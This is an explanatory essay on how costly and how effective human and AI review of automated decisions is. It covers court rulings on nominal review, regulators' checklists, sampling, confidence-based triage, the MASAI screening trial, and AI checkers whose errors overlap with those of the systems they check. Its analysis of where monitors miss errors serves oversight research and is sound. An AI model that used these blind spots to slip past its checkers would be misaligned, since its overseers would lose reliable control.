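The organisation saves €47,500 a month by choosing the quick review. With either review, it can truthfully tell the person affected that an employee made the final decision, and that person cannot know how long the employee took.

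Adding a reviewer can also free a system's owner from the duty to explain its decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) objects that people also need an explanation when an algorithm played a crucial part in a decision that a person formally made. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

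Public bodies have a similar incentive. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch agencies need no specific law to use software that selects people for closer examination, if they first deal with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. An agency that employs reviewers can therefore avoid asking parliament for a new law.

Nominal review does not legally earn any of these benefits. But an owner loses them only if somebody shows that the review was nominal.

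### How courts have treated nominal review

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola did this in three linked cases before the Amsterdam court in April 2023. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

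The lower court had accepted that this was a real review, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023) reports. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Three of the four drivers won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

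The court therefore looked for evidence of what the reviewers had done, and ruled against Uber when the company produced none. This precedent helps people who suspect that a human review was only nominal, since only the company has the records. But the court did not say how good a review must be. A company could respond by holding a five-minute interview with each driver and keeping a note of it.

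In a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies banks with credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a decision on a person's application counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated score. This applies even if a human makes the final decision, according to a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The test is how much influence the score has, so having a person sign the decision letters does not make the decision any less automated. It is less clear how the test applies when a reviewer works carefully but agrees with an accurate score 98% of the time.

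In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. The fine covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

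A fine of this size is easily large enough to make a company hire reviewers. In the example above, quick review saves €570,000 a year, and even a 0.1% yearly chance of an €825 million fine would outweigh that saving. But the regulator fined Uber for having nobody in the process, so a company that fears the same penalty has a strong reason to add a reviewer and a much weaker one to give that reviewer ten minutes per case. The company may also hope to pay less in the end, since companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

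### What regulators ask about time and performance

European regulators have tried to describe meaningful review in more detail. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, warns that review becomes less meaningful the less time the reviewer has, but says there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount of time depends on the context. It also accepts a version of step 2 of the argument, that a reviewer who does not understand the algorithm would essentially have to re-evaluate the whole case.

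In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Much of the report lists mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. In May 2026, it published *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*.

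| Document | Time per decision | Workload | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025 | Asks how long reviewers have; sets no minimum | Asks how many cases they review a day and whether they have a quota to meet | Override rates; planted errors; some cases decided without the algorithm |
| EDPS report, September 2025 | "Sufficient" time, depending on the decision | Warns against overload | Audits of how often reviewers follow the system; simulated errors |
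| EDPS checklist, May 2026 | Average reaction time | A maximum per shift; no other tasks during review | Error detection rate; override rate; planted errors; a sample of logged decisions |

The final Dutch guidance of July 2025 also calls for manageable workloads and for monitoring override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

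These criteria are much closer to what matters than the mere presence of a person, but they contain almost no thresholds. An institution that follows the checklist must set a maximum workload per shift, but it could set that maximum at 900 decisions, which leaves 30 seconds for each in a shift of seven and a half hours. The EDPS also states that the checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance.

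Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. An audit cited by the EDPS found that, in 95% of cases, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. As with approval prompts for AI agents, such a high rate of agreement could mean that the officers were not thinking or that the system was usually right.

Planting errors gives a clearer answer and takes little time. If the organisation in the example added 100 faulty decisions to its 10,000, reviewing those 100 carefully would take only 17 hours. If the reviewers caught 70, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. A law could require a minimum detection rate and let the organisation work out how many minutes of review that takes. Somebody other than the owner would have to choose the errors, since an owner who wants a good result could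 plant obvious ones.

The checklist suggests sampling logged decisions, for example 10% of them, which would also expose nominal review. Carefully checking 1,000 decisions takes 167 hours, which is twice as long as reviewing all 10,000 for 30 seconds each, but a tenth as long as checking them all carefully. But as the EDPS warns, sampling comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Green's case against oversight policies

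*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the whole approach is a mistake. It examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and finds two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. This leads to the second flaw, which is that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and so help governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected. Officials and suppliers can then blame any harm on the employees who operate the system.

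Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines give good evidence of the first flaw, although they also show people catching some errors. Whether that is enough depends on how many errors the system makes and how serious they are. The second flaw is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms an agency would have rejected if it could not promise a human check. Some examples fit, though, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which the EDPS says recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers had assumed that doctors would catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

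Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

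This proposal has an economic advantage that Green does not stress. The cost of reviewing every decision grows with the number of decisions, while an evaluation before launch costs about the same for 10,000 decisions as for a million. At ten minutes each, rechecking 300 cases takes 50 hours once, while reviewing 10,000 decisions a month takes 1,667 hours every month. An owner who tests before launch therefore keeps nearly all the savings from automation. Such a test would probably have stopped Robodebt, whose flaw was visible in the department's own pilot.

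But the agency writes its own justification and wants the system approved, so the reviewers need the skill and time to find weaknesses in that justification. Otherwise, their review could become nominal too. An evaluation also goes out of date when the software or the cases change. Green's proposal covers governments, which answer to voters, so a private insurer would need some other body, such as a regulator, to approve its program.

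### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person beside an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, this person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the company that designed or deployed it.

In the Tempe crash, for example, investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The driver was at fault, but Uber's decisions had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous.

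Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the Dutch consultation, describes the same problem. Responding organisations warned that errors often result from wider choices, while responsibility shifts to individual reviewers. The reviewers' presence can then make the system seem legitimate and make it harder to hold anyone to account.

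Misplaced blame can also make human review worse. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff could correct the result, but a handbook told them that the system recorded every change. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely corrected anything. Agreeing with the algorithm was quicker and safer because it required no explanation.

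The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that organisations let reviewers overrule the algorithm without punishing them for honest mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the underlying cause of each failure. Both are sensible, but an organisation that wants somebody to blame has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

### The case for requiring a person

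Human review can still do things that an evaluation before launch cannot. A reviewer may recognise that a misplaced comma has turned an ordinary sum into a suspicious one, or that an employee clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment. Somebody also has to hear the affected person's side. Uber's interview with the fourth driver may have been the only chance any of the four had to explain what had happened.

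A named reviewer also gives a court someone to question. Uber lost largely because it could not describe what its reviewers had done. If the law had not required human reviewers, the drivers could not have won by showing that the review was meaningless.

Reviewing only the decisions that people contest takes much less time than reviewing everything. If people contest 5% of the 10,000 decisions, the organisation can spend ten minutes on each of those 500 in the 83 hours it would take to glance at all 10,000. This is clearly a better use of the time for errors that people notice. But it doesn't catch errors that people don't notice, and some people don't know they can ask for a review. In research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

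A legislature that wants a real check of every decision could set staffing rules, such as a limit of 50 decisions a day per reviewer. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that would allow nine minutes per decision, and an organisation with 10,000 decisions a month would need about ten reviewers. Inspectors could enforce the limit by comparing the number of decisions with the payroll. The rule would not guarantee attention, since a reviewer could still approve a case in 30 seconds and spend the rest of the time on something else. But it would remove the organisation's reason to hurry reviewers, and planted errors could reveal whether they were reading the cases.

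Economics would still limit what staffing rules can achieve. In the insurance office, a fully staffed system would save its owner only a tenth of the labour, so many owners would go back to deciding by hand. For tasks like this, an effective oversight law comes close to a ban on automation. Legislators may accept that when a mistake can make someone lose their home, but owners would probably resist the law or comply in name only.

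### Making the owner pay for errors

Liability raises the owner's cost when an error goes uncaught, and lets the owner decide whether to check more, buy better software or pay compensation. The cost of liability falls as the system improves, while a required reviewer costs the same whether the system is wrong in 10% of cases or 0.1%.

In the earlier example, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes of people's time, including 60 of the owner's. Suppose some of the people harmed recover compensation from the owner for the other 540 minutes.

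| Share of victims who recover their loss | Owner's average cost per escaped error | Owner's best checking time | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 0 min | 10% |
| One in ten | 114 min | 3.7 min | 4.8% |
| All | 600 min | 12.3 min | 0.85% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of having to pay damages makes some checking worthwhile and roughly halves the number of errors that go uncaught. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, courts would have to award ten times the loss to get the full effect.

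Like appeals, liability depends on victims who notice an error, can prove it and think it worth pursuing. It is therefore weakest for small errors that are hard to notice, unless many victims can sue together. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI systems obtain evidence, but in February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal.

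Compensation may also be too small to influence a large company. Uber told Reuters that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If each had lost €10,000, full compensation would total €1.26 million. The fine is €825 million, though it also covers temporary suspensions and other years. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, so it would have been just as large even if most of the deactivations had been justified.

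Liability and oversight laws can support each other, since people can sue more easily when they have a legal right to learn how a company reached its decision. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped French Uber drivers seek data about the automated decisions that affected their work. It is now preparing a class action to claim compensation for drivers, according to Sterling.

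## Can checking be made much cheaper than the task?

Owners who have to pay for errors will look for cheaper ways to find them. Instead of having a person work through every output, as assumed so far, an owner could check a random sample, send people only the doubtful cases, demand output that a computer can test, or have a second AI system do the checking. All four can cut the human effort of checking to a small fraction of the effort of doing the task, but each misses different errors.

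### Random sampling

Suppose the insurance office's program decides 10,000 claims, and the office wants to show that fewer than 1% of the decisions are wrong. By the earlier calculation for clean audits, a clerk who checks 299 random claims and finds no errors can conclude this with 95% confidence. At nine minutes a claim, this takes 45 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for checking them all. To allow for one error in the sample, the office needs to check 473 claims, and to allow for two, 628. It must choose the sample size beforehand, because an office that keeps adding claims until the result looks good will pass too often when its true error rate is 1% or more.

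The number hardly depends on how many claims there are, so the same sample would do for a million.

The office needs a much larger sample if the program's error rate is only somewhat below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, the office would have to check roughly 1,900 claims, which takes 285 hours, to have about an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

Sampling also corrects very few errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the program gets 50 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and the clerk's sample of 299 contains one or two of them. The rest stay wrong. With a million claims, about 5,000 people would be left with wrong decisions.

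*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points out that network security relies on sampling, such as logging one data packet in every thousand. Sampling works for detecting attacks that send many packets, because the sample will probably include some of them. It also works for checking claims when the errors have a common cause, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because one bad case can lead the owner to all the others. An isolated error will go unnoticed unless it happens to be in the sample.

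### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Deming's all-or-none rule applies when nothing distinguishes the parts beforehand. It no longer applies if a program can mark its doubtful answers. The insurance office's break-even error rate was 1.5%, so if 1% of decisions are wrong, checking them all takes more time than it saves. But suppose the program's confidence ratings single out 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors, an error rate of 8%. Checking them takes 150 hours and saves up to 800 hours of later repairs. The other 9,000 claims have an error rate of 0.2% and are not worth checking.

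In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how well this works on the kinds of documents that financial firms handle. Four language models did six kinds of task, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling a balance with a list of transactions, under three sets of instructions. Ahuja then calculated the review burden, which is the share of output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors under a limit, here 1%.

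| Instructions to the model | Accuracy | Review burden | Configurations within the limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Also cite a source and state a confidence for each answer | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Also reread the output and correct it | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

A configuration is one model doing one kind of task with one set of instructions. Ahuja chose the confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, because a firm would have to set its threshold on past cases and apply it to new ones. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same cases would have put the burden for the second set of instructions at 40%, so a firm that does this will underestimate the work.

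Citing sources and stating confidence halved the review burden, but errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 configurations. Rereading took 2.3 times as long as the plain task, and Ahuja detected no gain in accuracy from it.

The starting figure of 100% is strict because Ahuja assumed that without confidence ratings a reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. But the models made no errors when extracting fixed fields under any of the three sets of instructions. A firm that discovered this by sampling could stop reviewing that task and get some of the same saving without ratings. Ahuja also used synthetic documents for four of the six tasks, and real documents are messier.

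Similarly accurate programs can need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% for the agent and its reviewers together, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

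Chatrath and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the whole arrangement as

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of answers that nobody reviews, *a* is the accuracy of those answers, and *h* is the accuracy of the reviewed ones. They assumed that *h* was 90% and did not measure it. For Sonnet 5, *c* was 70.4% and *R* came out at 85.6%, above the target because they had built in a margin. It follows that *a* was about 84%, so roughly one in six of the unreviewed answers was wrong. For GPT-5.4 it was more than one in five.

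Few hospitals would accept that, and a stricter target removes most of the saving. At a target of 85%, each of the 16 agents needed review of more than 90% of its cases. Comparisons between agents are also rough, because the threshold can only be set at a confidence level the agent actually uses. Two other agents with identical accuracy needed review of 33.9% and 61.9% of their cases, and the one that needed more review had the better confidence ratings.

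### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

Selective review has worked best in a medical trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

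*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. The last row of the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It counts cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

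| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists in a mammography screening trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard double reading, with almost the same number of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists. After screening, 82 cancers came to light in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other.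 That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

This is strong evidence that people can check less without missing more. However, a radiologist still read every woman's images at least once. The trial removed most of the second readings, but it did not test what happens when no radiologist reads the images. The program's marks, a smaller change to the radiologists' work, may also explain the extra cancers found, even without the scoring.

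The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that came closer to testing the program alone. AI by itself detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%. Neither result shows whether women live longer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

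### Errors made with confidence

Selective review cannot find an error that the program rates as safe. In the insurance office, 20 wrong decisions remained among the 9,000 claims rated with high confidence. To find each one, a clerk would have to check 450 claims on average, which would take more than 67 hours. If the ratings contained no information, the 1,000 "doubtful" claims would include only ten errors, the same 1% as the rest, and the office would again face Deming's choice between checking every claim and checking none.

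Some models' confidence ratings give little help in deciding which answers to check. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. One of them used only five confidence levels, and the method sent all its answers to review. When Ahuja's models summarised real fund documents, a correct statement had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Reliable ratings would have saved the most work here, because summaries are among the outputs that take longest to check by hand.

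A confident error can mislead the reviewer too. Sánchez describes reading experiments in which people's accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These experiments were smaller and less realistic than MASAI, but they point to a weakness in any system that uses scores to divide up the work. If the program overlooks a cancer, it gives the images a low score, so only one radiologist reads them, and there may be no mark showing that person where to look.

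An owner can at least measure the problem by checking some confident answers at random. But with 20 errors in 9,000 claims, a sample of 299 would contain an error only about half the time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes avoid this search by requiring output that comes with a proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and that their only mathematical guidance was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about which part to finish next.

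The proof has 13 million lines. A person reading one line per second would need about 3,600 hours, but nobody has to read it, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Human checking was much less reliable even on a far shorter text. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles then spent a year trying to repair it.

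A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. If somebody had written "odd" instead of "positive" in the statement of Fermat's theorem, Lean would have accepted a proof of a few lines, since two odd numbers always add up to an even one. That proof would be valid but worthless. This kind of error is easy to rule out for Fermat's theorem because the statement is short and a program confirmed that it matches the one in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

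Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads an earlier effort to write such a proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* reports that he has a five-year grant for it and thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' result. The theorem was already known to be true, but checking its proof now takes less human time. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or fragments of text, to write a version that a computer could check. Buzzard told Anthropic that he expects similar techniques to lighten the load on people who review new proofs.

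Few office tasks can be stated as clearly as Fermat's Last Theorem. To prove that a program pays benefits to everyone entitled to them, somebody would first have to translate the benefit rules, including phrases such as "reasonable efforts to find work", into formal language. The proof would not reveal a mistake in those definitions. Still, people would have to check the definitions only once for each version of the rules, however many claims the program decided.

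Partial checks need less preparation. When a model quotes a source, a simple search can confirm that the passage exists. In Ahuja's study, about 7% of the quoted passages did not exist, even though the instructions required citations. The search takes no human time. But a real quotation may not support the claim beside it, just as code that passes its tests may still need fixing.

### AI systems as checkers

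Where no proof is possible, a second AI system can read every output and pass the suspicious ones to a person. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code works similarly, and in Anthropic's test it stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

Agents often leave evidence that a checker could use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The errors typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, which left time to intervene.

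Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence, together with measures such as comparing an agent's beliefs with the outside world, could have caught most of these failures. They inferred this from the records and did not test judges on them. They studied only failed runs, so their results do not show how often a judge would interrupt a successful one. They also relied on an AI model to label the errors.

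The main objection is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the program it checks. Suppose the insurance program makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims and a checker catches 90% of them, leaving ten undetected. If a flaw they share causes half of the mistakes, the checker approves all 50 of those and misses five of the others, leaving 55 undetected. A third model with the same flaw would not catch the 50 either. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates "false confidence" for this reason, though they offer a theoretical argument and no measurements.

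*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. That baseline is a little low, because some wrong options tempt anyone who half knows the subject. But the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Models acting as judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

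Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

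A majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority did slightly worse than the average model. Adding weaker models to a panel made the errors more independent, but the larger panel was right only 91.5% of the time on the first set. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which cause correct judgments to be marked wrong.

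The overlap is a particular problem for owners who use a cheap checker first and send its doubtful cases to a better one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised grading models with general language models. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of the cheaper graders made, so passing cases up to them helped little.

An AI checker can still be useful if it catches enough errors to be worth running, and the people it replaces also tend to accept the machine's mistakes. The evidence suggests that an owner gains more from giving the checker different information than from buying it from a different company. A checker that looks up the hospital's bill can find a wrong amount even if it would have misread the claim form the same way the program did.

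### What monitors cost to run

An AI checker has to process everything the first system produces. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting violations of its rules once added 23% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that looks risky. A bank may also find it too expensive to store a log of every step and tool call its agents make, and other companies may hold part of the data.

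The larger cost is often paying people to examine the alarms. If a checker flags 90 of the program's 100 mistakes and also 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, the clerk has 585 claims to check. That takes 88 hours, about 6% of the time needed to check everything. Suppose the program improves and makes only ten mistakes. The checker flags nine of them and about 500 correct decisions, so the clerk still spends 76 hours, and only one alarm in 57 is real. That rate is just above the office's break-even error rate, so checking the alarms is barely worthwhile, and the clerk is once again looking for rare errors.

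Security teams already work under these conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They recommend closer monitoring for agents that can do serious harm, such as those that check loan applications, than for agents that summarise meetings. The number of alarms grows with the output, unlike the size of a random sample, so an office with a million claims would need about 8,800 hours to examine its alarms at the first error rate.

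### Who checks the checker?

The checker's records do not show how many errors it misses, because a mistake that both systems miss is not flagged. To find out, a person has to check some of the outputs that the checker passed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that the judges share.

Rare errors make it harder to measure a checker's detection rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 100 ordinary outputs, of which two are defective. If the checker misses one, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. At that error rate, a clerk would have to spend 300 hours checking about 2,000 claims to collect 40 real errors. The owner can instead sample more of the cases likely to be wrong and adjust the result for their true frequency, but somebody must first know which cases those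 are.

The trusted answers may also be wrong. In one of Ahuja's cases, a client's figures fell just below all the legal thresholds for a category, but the answer key treated them as meeting them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

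A person can test the program and all its checkers together by sampling the final decisions, so an owner does not need an endless chain of checkers. A clean sample takes the same 45 hours whether there are 10,000 claims or a million. The result applies only until the system changes, and Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. If the supplier updated the model every month, the office would spend 45 hours a month on these tests, or 3% of the time it would take to check 10,000 claims in full.
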